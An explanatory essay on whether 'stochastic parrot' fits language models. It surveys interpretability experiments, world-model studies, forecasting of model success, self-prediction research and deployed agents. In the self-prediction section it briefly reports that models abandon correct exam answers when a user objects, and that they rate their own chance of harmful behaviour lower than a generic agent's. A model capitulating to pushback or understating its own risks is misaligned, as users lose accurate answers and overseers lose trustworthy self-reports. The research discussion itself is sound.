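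Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet with a first line ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead, and its earlier words changed to fit the new ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70% of the lines ended with the chosen word. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied, so the model may not always plan, or the tool may have missed some plans.

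The model still produced one token at a time, but few people told that it "just predicts the next word" would expect a word several tokens ahead to influence the next one.

Another part of the parrot description is that a model recombines word forms. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same features were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the original prompt. These features evidently don't stand for the word forms of any one language.

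The model's method of addition fits the parrot description better. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used in this case.

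So the model adds by combining several partial rules, and it has memorised at least one of them, the rule for 6 and 9. But the same rule was active in very different texts. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 helped the model complete the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the model's answer to 1998. The rule is about form, because it uses only last digits, but it gives correct results because of how we write numbers, and schoolchildren use it too.

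Lindsey and colleagues write that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes reveal only a small part of what the model does. Their examples prove that these mechanisms exist but don't show how common they are.

### How often swapping a concept works

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported success rates over many prompts. They studied newer Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with a method that doesn't need a sparse autoencoder. They first measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final activations for the same token and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

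J = average of (change in final activations / change in activations at this layer)

They used J to calculate a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Pushing the activations in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some point. The method can also show which words the model is disposed to write but has not written.

For example, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In the middle layers, "spider" was among the highest-ranked words, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

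They repeated this with 50 two-step questions. They also tested whether a single swap carries over to different questions, such as whether replacing France with China changes the capital, language and continent in the model's answers. In the table, a trial succeeds if the answer that fits the swap becomes the model's most probable one.

| What they swapped | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken middle step, 50 questions | Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
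| Unspoken middle step, 50 questions | Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Unspoken middle step, 50 questions | Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| Country, month, animal or number word, 192 trials | Sonnet 4.5 | 40% |
| The same, at double strength | Sonnet 4.5 | 53% |

The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would insert the new answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

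Most of the failures occurred where the concept had been only weakly present before the swap, and number words did worst. The model may handle small numbers differently, or it may represent them in a form the method can't detect, since the method can only find concepts that correspond to a single token.

Some of the model's abilities don't depend on these representations. In one experiment, researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read a Spanish passage. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest word directions at each token, over a wide range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions dropped to nearly zero, while accuracy on simple classification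 tasks hardly changed. The model still wrote fluently, but its continuations tended to be generic and to miss what the particular text was about.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a "global workspace", a neuroscience theory's term for the brain activity that people can report and reason with. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of the research, contrasts such activity with the circuits that adjust our posture without our noticing. The researchers don't claim that this settles whether models have experiences. Their more important finding for the parrot debate is that a model can write fluently without multi-step inference. Fluency is therefore poor evidence of inference, as critics have long said, but this model was capable of both until the researchers suppressed its multi-step inference.

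### Accurate orbits without Newton's force

A network can also make excellent predictions without learning the rules that generated its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton's law, this force is

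F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted them, and it found a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the data the network was working on.

The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an ellipse. The network could therefore predict the orbits well without anything like Newton's law, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did by treating orbits as ellipses. The experiment shows that accurate predictions don't establish that a network has found the law behind them. It leaves open whether a network could learn the law from data that required it.

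Vafa and colleagues used a more general version of this test on Othello. They assigned 0 or 1 to each board position at random, trained a network on a few examples, and looked at its predictions for the rest. They repeated this with many random assignments and calculated two scores:

respecting the board = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

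A network that always predicts 0 gets a perfect score for respecting the board but zero for distinguishing boards, so a network has to do well on both. The networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves.

This need not conflict with the edits to Othello-GPT, because the two experiments test different things. The edits show that the network uses the board to predict legal moves, the task it was built for. Vafa and colleagues show that networks of this kind rely more on the legal moves than on the board when learning a new task from a few examples. They also found that networks which did better on their test were better at learning new tasks that depended on the board. Their standard is stricter because it requires a network to be able to use its world model for more than one purpose.

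### How far to trust the features

Holtzman and Tan doubt that sparse autoencoders are reliable enough to discover unknown concepts. They say there is plenty of evidence against the method and cite three studies from 2024 and 2025, but don't explain the reasons.

Anthropic's 2025 study, which used a close relative of the tool, shows several ways features can be misleading. The copy of the model left out part of the model's activity, and nobody could interpret the missing part. The copy also didn't show how the model selects which earlier tokens to draw on, although one of the important steps in the French example seemed to depend on that selection. The labels are people's summaries of the texts in which a feature is active, and Lindsey and colleagues call some of their own labels very rough.

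Interventions give some protection against mislabelling, because replacing a wrongly labelled "Texas" feature would be unlikely to make the model answer "Sacramento". But to make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength. A change that large may show what the network can be forced to do rather than what it normally does.

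These doubts are most serious for claims that a model lacks a concept because researchers found no feature for it. They matter less for the main results about world models. The Othello experiments used only probes and edits based on them, and Gurnee and colleagues got their success rates without a sparse autoencoder.

### Does looking inside outrank testing from outside?

Some researchers seem to think that a rigorous claim about a language model has to be about its parameters. Holtzman and Tan call this an aesthetic bias. They write that if we discovered an intelligent alien species, we could learn things by playing cards with it that would be hard to learn by dissection. The probabilities a network outputs are as objective as its parameters. The only completely faithful account of its internals is the whole calculation, which doesn't explain anything.

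They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing system: what it computes, the procedure it uses, and how that procedure is physically carried out. Given 36 + 59, the model computes a sum by combining a rough estimate with the last digit, and particular numbers and parameters in the network carry out that procedure. They think prompts are best for finding out what a model computes, internal methods are best for the physical details, and both can help explain the procedure.

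Holtzman and Tan also complain that work on the internals has largely confirmed what researchers already suspected. This is fair for the Dallas example, where the researchers presumably expected to find Texas, but less so for addition, where they could not have inferred the method from the answer "95" and the model's own account was wrong. The addition finding also suggests a new prompting study. If the model combines a last digit with a rough estimate, its wrong answers to harder sums should often be exactly ten too high or too low, whereas a pupil who forgets to carry the 1 is always too low.

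Evidence from outputs can also correct conclusions drawn from a network's internals. Vafa and colleagues argue that when a probe can read several quantities from the same activations, it can't show which of them the network uses, so they tested what networks did on new tasks. Researchers also use outputs to check the results of interventions. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's actual answers as the most important check on their diagrams, partly because the design of the test guarantees some of the predicted effects inside the network.

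Neither behavioural tests nor evidence from inside the network is better in general. The owner of the kettle shop can learn from 200 prompts whether her assistant makes more mistakes when the return period is on page ten, without knowing which activations are responsible. An account of the mechanism might help her predict whether it would still make them with a completely different document, but she probably couldn't get one, because companies rarely release the parameters of their best models.

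Gilestro concludes that the two kinds of evidence together rule out crude accounts that treat language models as mere mimics, but leave open whether the models understand anything.

### A model of the world, and what it is about

According to the 2021 paper, a language model's text doesn't rest on "any model of the world", because the training involved no listener. Othello-GPT is a counterexample if a model of the world means an internal representation of a situation that the network uses to produce its output. It was trained only to predict the next token, on data that included neither a listener nor a picture of the board, yet its moves follow the board it represents internally, even when that board is impossible.

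The experiments with Texas and the spider support the same conclusion for ordinary language. They are less direct evidence against the paper's claim about base models, because the Claude models had also gone through post-training. The planned rhymes show that a model can plan ahead, but a planned word isn't a representation of a situation.

Several other findings fit a patchwork of rules just as well. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds with partial rules, the orbit network had no single law of gravity, and Othello-GPT seems to use shortcuts late in the game. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) claim that transformers rely mainly on which words occur together and therefore fail to form globally consistent representations. The interventions contradict this if it means that models represent only these patterns. But global consistency is a much higher standard,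 and a swap that works in 40% of trials falls far short of it. A defender of the 2021 sentence could retreat to the claim that language models have no complete or consistent model of the world, which may well be true but is weaker than the claim that they have none.

None of these experiments shows that a model's words refer to anything outside text. A program generated the 20 million Othello games, so the network's "board" had no actual discs to refer to. The Texas swap shows that the model's representation of Texas is connected to those of Dallas and Austin roughly as the state is connected to the two cities, but not that these representations refer to the real places. A model trained on Tolkien may have similar connections between Gondor and its capital, Minas Tirith, and a swap might well work there too, although neither place exists.

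If meaning lies in the relations between concepts, such connections are already part of it, but they aren't enough under Bender and Koller's definition, which requires a relation to something outside language. A map of Texas is a map of a real place partly because of how somebody came to draw it, and editing the map can't reveal how it was drawn.

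## Which descriptions predict behaviour

Two people can read the same studies and still describe a language model differently. If their descriptions lead them to expect different outputs, each can predict outputs that nobody has seen yet and compare the predictions with the results. They can do this without agreeing on what meaning is, as long as they agree on how to score the predictions.

### The Brier score

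The usual score for probabilities comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. For each question, let p be the probability that a forecaster gives to a correct answer, and let y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

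Suppose a model answers 90% of common questions and 30% of rare ones correctly, and a test contains equal numbers of both. It gets 60% right overall. A forecaster who knows only this average says 60% for every question and scores

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

Someone who knows the condition predicts a 90% chance of a correct answer for common questions and 30% for rare ones. She scores 0.09 on the common questions and 0.21 on the rare ones, averaging 0.15. She can't reach zero because she doesn't know which rare questions the model will get right.

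Exaggeration doesn't pay. If the true chance of a correct answer is t, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of

t(1 − t) + (p − t)²

and the second term is zero only if she says t.

"Stochastic parrot" doesn't give a value for p, so it can't be compared with other descriptions in this way unless someone adds a rule for calculating p from features of a question. Someone who uses the label might argue that a system which recombines familiar word sequences should do well on common questions and almost always fail on rare ones. An enthusiast might expect the model to do equally well on both.

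| Forecaster | Common questions | Rare questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the condition | 90% | 30% | 0.15 |
| Sceptic | 90% | 5% | 0.18 |
| Knows only the average | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Enthusiast | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |

The sceptic is too pessimistic about rare questions but still beats the forecaster who knows the average, because her rule accounts for rarity. Her score comes from that rule rather than the label, so the enthusiast could match it by adopting her numbers without changing his mind about meaning. McCoy and colleagues used a similar rule to make their predictions about ciphers and remained agnostic about meaning.

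Some published descriptions give probabilities. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) fits a statistical model of the chance that a language model will carry out a word replacement correctly under a given load, which depends on factors such as the length of the text and the number of rules. Such a description could give the owner of the kettle shop a probability for page ten.

### Predicting success question by question

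Real questions differ in more ways than how common they are. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, to predict which questions a model would get right. Eleven scales cover general demands, such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds. Five cover knowledge, for example of the natural or social sciences. The other two are atypicality (how unusual the question is) and volume (how much material it contains). Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". The researchers first checked GPT-4o's ratings on a sample of questions and found that they mostly agreed with the consensus of five people.

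The researchers ran 15 models on the questions, from Babbage-002, an old base model that got 10% right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. For each model, they trained a separate forecaster on that model's results. Each forecaster was a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. Its only inputs for each question were the 18 ratings and a number for how hard the answer was to guess.

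Zhou and colleagues scored the forecasts mainly by AUROC. This is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong, counting ties as half. A forecaster who knows only the model's average gets 0.5, because she gives every question the same forecast. In the invented example, the forecaster who knows the condition gets 0.81.

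The random forests averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, with more accurate models weighted more heavily. They averaged 0.81 on tasks absent from their training data and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were absent. However, the language model's own training text may well have included these tasks.

AUROC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so a forecaster could halve all its probabilities and keep the same AUROC. Zhou and colleagues therefore also checked whether, for instance, the model got about 70% of questions right when the forecast was 70%. The average gap between forecast and actual accuracy was about one percentage point on familiar tasks, two on new tasks and four on new benchmarks.

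An alternative forecaster, a Llama model fine-tuned to read the questions directly, did just as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. Training it for a single model took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the random forest took four seconds on an ordinary processor, according to the 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues. They also report that on new benchmarks the forecasts got worse mainly for reasoning models, partly because there were too few questions hard enough for such models to fail.

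Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a short account of research the company took part in, reports that predictions for models such as GPT-4o were about 88% accurate on new tasks. This figure is probably the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which applies to familiar tasks and isn't the percentage of predictions that were correct. On new tasks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.85.

The scales help to explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. One of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, a much harder set of mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues put the model's ability in quantitative reasoning at 4.5, so it should solve about half of the questions at that level. A typical GSM8K problem is at level 2, and a typical hard OlymMATH problem is at 4 or 5. Microsoft concludes that AI systems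 can reason, but only up to a point. A critic could accept these numbers and still argue that the model may have solved the problems by some means other than reasoning. But the 4.5 rating would lead us to expect both scores, whereas simply saying that the model can or can't reason would not.

Atypicality is the most relevant scale for the parrot debate, because someone who thinks that models mostly repeat familiar text should expect it to account for most of the predictive power. They could enter a forecaster that uses only this scale. In this collection, though, unusual questions also tended to be demanding in other ways, so a good score would be hard to interpret. A better test would use questions that are unusual but easy, such as joining the second letters of a list of words.

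### Forecasting software agents

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and they only answered questions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted which programming tasks an agent would complete. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions. The researchers adapted a method from school testing, in which

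P(success) = σ(ability of the model + ability of the scaffold − difficulty of the task)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If the abilities add up to 2 and the difficulty is 1, the chance of success is σ(1), or 73%.

The method estimates the difficulty of a new task from its description, the surrounding code, the tests and the correct solution. The table gives AUROC, and the last column shows the AUROC the method can reach when it is given the results it is supposed to predict.

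| What was new | Test set | Averages only | Forecast | With the results known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Combinations of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |

Averages alone score above 0.5 here because the forecasts cover many agents and tasks. Anyone who knows which agents are strong, or which tasks most agents fail, can rank the results fairly well.

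New combinations of a familiar model and a familiar scaffold were the easiest to forecast, and the method can't make forecasts for a model that wasn't in its data. It also works best when given the correct solution. When one version had only the task description, its AUROC on SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.845 to 0.786. Unlike a benchmark's designer, someone deciding whether to give an agent a job doesn't have the solution.

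Published figures don't always separate forecasts from fits. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports 0.937 for a similar formula, but the researchers tested the formula on the same results they had used to fit it. That figure belongs with the last column of the table and provides little evidence of how well the formula would predict new results.

Other researchers have extended the 18 scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) links them to estimates of how many people in the world could answer each question. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) examines what models tend to do rather than what they can do.

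### What people expect

Most users judge a model by the answers they have seen rather than with a random forest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how the model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such responses on questions from 79 tasks.

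For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers trained BERT to predict when they would, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81. It predicted that people were more likely to change their estimate after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than a right one (32%).

Such generalisations can make a more capable model perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard problem may give it all her maths questions. If those are divided equally among the three areas, it will get two-thirds of them right. The first model, which she trusts only with arithmetic, will correctly answer every question she gives it.

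Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan then used BERT's estimates in place of people's and compared them with the real answers of eight models. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best when a mistake counted as no worse than a missed opportunity. It matched them worst for a simulated cautious user, who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of its answer. They conclude that larger models can give users false confidence.

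This result is weaker than it sounds. In the cautious setting, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, the small Alpaca, scored 0.392, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score in that setting depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The scores imply that people would have given the model, on average, a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, whichever model they were judging. People who have seen a single answer seem bad at predicting where any of these models will fail. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and people may have learned more about chatbots since then.

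Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that fluent text misleads readers. This study doesn't test that warning directly, because it varied which answers people saw, not how fluent they were. An experimenter could show one group a model's original answers and another group the same answers in clumsy wording, then ask both to forecast the model's next 50 answers. If fluency misleads, the first group should give higher probabilities and get a worse Brier score. If both groups gave the same forecasts, that would count against the warning, at least as it concerns trust. Readers might still imagine a speaker behind the text, as the paper also claimed.

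### Asking the model itself

Users can also ask a model how it will behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether the replies predict behaviour, using nine evaluations and nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. In one evaluation, a user objects after the model has answered an exam question correctly. The researchers measured how often each model then gave up its correct answer in each subject, and asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

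| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, from the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance, so asking about the model itself rather than AI agents in general had no detectable effect. A model's predictions about itself also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Apparently, when a model describes itself, it mostly describes AI assistants in general. Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent, by 15 percentage points on average.

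Blandfort and Pawar found no evidence that the newest and largest models did better. A model also had no advantage when reading a record of its own past behaviour, since another model that read the same record made better predictions (0.28 against 0.19).

The figure of 0.53 requires measuring the other models in the same situations first. It is also an average over very different evaluations. The correlation was 0.83 for exam subjects, because models agree closely on which ones are hard. On a test of whether agents keep to a policy, models differed so much that other models' behaviour did not help predict a given model's (−0.09). Self-knowledge would have been most useful there, but the models' predictions of their own behaviour reached only 0.11, even when they were shown the test questions. However, they saw only the opening of each task, and it may be hard for anyone to predict how a long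 interaction will go.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found much the same for knowledge. They asked 20 models whether they could answer certain questions, and a model's estimate predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. The reasoning models tried to solve the mathematics problems before replying, which made mathematics look like an exception.

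Felix Binder and colleagues had earlier reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour can do so better than outside observers. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training improved self-prediction, but only on material similar to the training data, and the training changed the behaviour the model was learning to predict. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for this change by measuring the model's ability again after training.

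These results fit the parrot description quite well. A model that had learned what people write about AI assistants, but nothing about itself, would give such answers, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the answers do come from such writing. But they didn't trace the answers to any training text, and they didn't test people. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour, so errors of this kind don't by themselves show that a model is a parrot.

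### A fair contest

Gilestro's concession test asks sceptics to name in advance the result that would change their minds. A forecasting contest asks the same of both sides, and it asks for probabilities. It might work like this:

1. The two sides choose several models and fix the versions and settings. At least one should be a base model, since the 2021 paper was mainly about those.
2. Each side registers a rule that turns any question into a probability, in enough detail for somebody else to apply it.
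3. Only then does a third party write the questions, all of them with answers that can be checked.
4. The third party applies both rules, runs the models and publishes every result.
5. The lower Brier score wins. A third entrant, which knows only each model's average on earlier questions, shows whether either rule is any use.

The rules have to be set before either side sees the questions. Otherwise, the two sides could try the questions on the models first, and the contest would test their honesty rather than how well their descriptions predict behaviour.

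Each question should come in several wordings, because a model may fail one and pass another. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) defines success as the probability of a correct answer over all reasonable wordings of a question. If a model gets four out of five wordings right, y is 0.8 instead of 0 or 1, and the formula for the Brier score stays the same.

The closer the two sides' predictions are, the more questions the test needs. Suppose the sceptic predicts 30% for a certain kind of question, the enthusiast predicts 80%, and the sceptic is right. With 100 questions, the sceptic's lead will be more than five times its standard error, so luck is very unlikely to reverse it. If they predict 60% and 65%, they will need about 1,500 questions before the lead of whoever is right is twice its standard error. Questions on which they agree don't help decide between them, so the third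 party should mostly write questions for which the two rules give different predictions.

Blandfort and Pawar showed that researchers can work under such rules. They wrote down their claims before they scored the final set of results, and reported the three that failed. They also estimated how well a perfect forecaster could have done, given the noise in the measurements. A contest needs such an estimate too, because a score of 0.15 is poor only if a much lower one, such as 0.05, was possible.

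The winner will have shown that her rule predicts the models' answers. The result needn't show how the models produce those answers or whether they understand the questions. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network predicted where planets would go without having found Newton's law, and a forecaster can likewise predict a language model's answers without knowing how it produces them. If a model answered every question correctly, the best rule would be to give a 100% chance of a correct answer each time. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition and denies that the model understood anything could still use that rule.

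## What deployed systems show

Much of the argument over "stochastic parrot" in 2026 was about whether the phrase describes only a language model or also the deployed system around it.

### The part and the whole

In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes running GPT-2, a base model from 2019, on her laptop to show how base models behave. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the sentence instead of answering, and made up a president who resigned under fire. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", GPT-2 continued that too, with a story about a Mrs. Taylor and her old documents. Claude wrote a clumsy poem that correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes.

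Piper thinks "stochastic parrot" suited models like GPT-2 but misleads people about ChatGPT or Claude because of post-training. She calls the claim that these newer models only predict the next word "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for statements that are rarely false but leave educated readers with the wrong idea.

A reader objected in the comments that all language models predict the next token at every stage of training. The reader added that post-training shifts the probabilities, but almost all the information is already in the base model. The reader is right about the mechanism, but "predicts" is a poor word for it once the probabilities no longer estimate how a typical document would continue.

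They also disagree about how much post-training contributes. Piper credits it with almost all the intelligent behaviour we see. Her examples can't show this, because GPT-2 is also much smaller than any current chatbot, and she admits it is a weak model. GPT-3, another base model, answered questions when researchers laid out the prompt as questions and answers. A fairer test would compare the base and post-trained versions of one model, each with the prompt layout that suits it best. If the base version did nearly as well, Piper's claim would be wrong for that model.

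Bender (2026) applies her description to deployed models as well as base models, writing in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are "only manipulating linguistic form". Margaret Mitchell, her co-author on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, says that "AI systems" aren't stochastic parrots. The two positions are compatible, because Bender is describing the language model and Mitchell the product around it. But a critic who applies "stochastic parrot" only to the language model can't use it to predict what the product will fail to do, because an accurate description of one part doesn't establish the limits of the whole.

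Even in 2021, the phrase "stochastic parrot" covered only part of the field. A critical essay, *polly wants a better argument*, points out that some systems were already learning from images and captions together in 2015, and that OpenAI announced CLIP, which connects images with text, two months before the parrot paper came out. The paper's claim was therefore narrower than many readers supposed. But the existence of other models doesn't make a claim about text-only models false, so the essay goes too far in concluding that the argument was obsolete when it appeared.

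### Flocks and simulated reasoning

An agent differs even more from a base model, because it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. In February, Salvaggio (2026) wrote in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* that the parrot description "holds". He proposed calling an agentic system a "stochastic flock", which he described as a stack of many parrots whose outputs interact.

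The name "stochastic parrot" leaves out an important part of deployed systems: the tools that check the model's output. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 30% of attempts, and an agent runs each attempt through a test that is always right. If the attempts are independent, the agent will have a correct program within ten attempts 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Nobody could predict that figure from the language model alone, because it also depends on the test.

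Salvaggio's main worry still holds despite this objection, because a test catches only the errors someone thought to test for. He imagines a household finance program with a fixed number that suits its maker, a single man, but leads to overdraft fees for a single mother. Even a thousand attempts won't fix the error if no test covers her case.

He has since moved away from the parrot metaphor for agents, and apparently from flocks as well. *On Flocks*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, gives three reasons. People often stop listening when they hear "stochastic parrots", Mitchell's clarification made him doubt that "flocks" was the right extension, and an earlier criticism from Bender made him wonder whether he was the right person to defend her work. These reasons concern communication rather than any discovery about agents, and he writes that he doesn't disagree with the original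 metaphor. "Flocks" may not have communicated much better. *Stochastic flock* (2026), a Making Science Public blog post about the new metaphor, describes it as even more baffling than the parrot.

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) agree with Bender that models trained to reason at length lack understanding and grounding, but they object to calling these models "stochastic parrots". They accept that the phrase might fit earlier models. A parrot learns nothing from its own squawking, they argue, whereas a reasoning model can write down a step, build on it, notice a mistake and change course. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual means, so a system that imitates a person thinking aloud can be reasoning even if it understands nothing.

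The line Kempt and Lavie draw between models trained to reason at length and earlier ones isn't sharp. In 2022, two years before OpenAI released o1, models already did better when "let's think step by step" was added to the prompt, so they could use their own output before anyone trained them to reason at length. Kempt and Lavie also mention an experiment by Pfau and colleagues that fits their argument badly. On some tasks, a model did just as well when meaningless filler tokens replaced its written reasoning, but failed without either. In those cases the model benefits from the extra computation and can't be getting information from the words. An experimenter could test whether a model is using its written reasoning in a particular case by changing one number in the middle of it. If the final answer doesn't change accordingly, the model probably wasn't using that step.

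### Mathematics and research

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it was released in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between strong systems.

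The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of those errors may have caused correct answers to be marked wrong in 2025, but they probably can't explain most of such a large rise.

In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hasn't released, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The rest have no Lean proofs, and OpenAI says they could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

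A successful Lean check establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but mathematicians still have to read the manuscripts to judge whether the statement matches the claim in the manuscript and whether the result is new or interesting. The number 722 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model tried and failed to solve. Since the public can't use the model, the manuscripts are evidence about what OpenAI has built and not about any product.

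Results are less impressive when nobody can check the answer mechanically. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

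The questions were well chosen, because a model can't have memorised the findings of an unpublished paper. But there were only two cases, and the judges had already worked on the questions themselves, so they were expert but perhaps also attached to their own approach. It would help to know how often the same judges would reject work by a capable person new to the project.

Piper writes that for almost any task on a computer, you will predict Claude best if you expect it to do what "a very smart, very motivated human would do". In this study, the agents' engineering fits that rule, but the rejected results may not. Her readers suggested other exceptions. One doubted that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could operate software designed for a mouse, and asked whether she would give it a credit card to book a trip. Another had asked Claude to add a major feature to a project, but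 spent so long hunting for subtle bugs that using Claude saved no time at best. Piper's rule is vague, but someone could use it to assign probabilities to specific outcomes and enter them in a forecasting contest.

### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored more than 0.5%, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026):

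| Harness | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, which doesn't favour any company's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with features for managing context that OpenAI designed | 99.9% |

A harness is the program that connects a model to a test, much like a software agent's scaffold. It gives the model the current state of the game, carries out the model's moves, and determines how much of the earlier play stays in the prompt. The amount kept presumably matters a great deal in a long game, because a model must rediscover the rules if its notes on them are no longer in the prompt.

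Both scores are correct. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true of Astra with OpenAI's own features. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare models from different companies. A sceptic quoting the lower score and an enthusiast quoting the higher one would seem to disagree about the model unless they named the harness.

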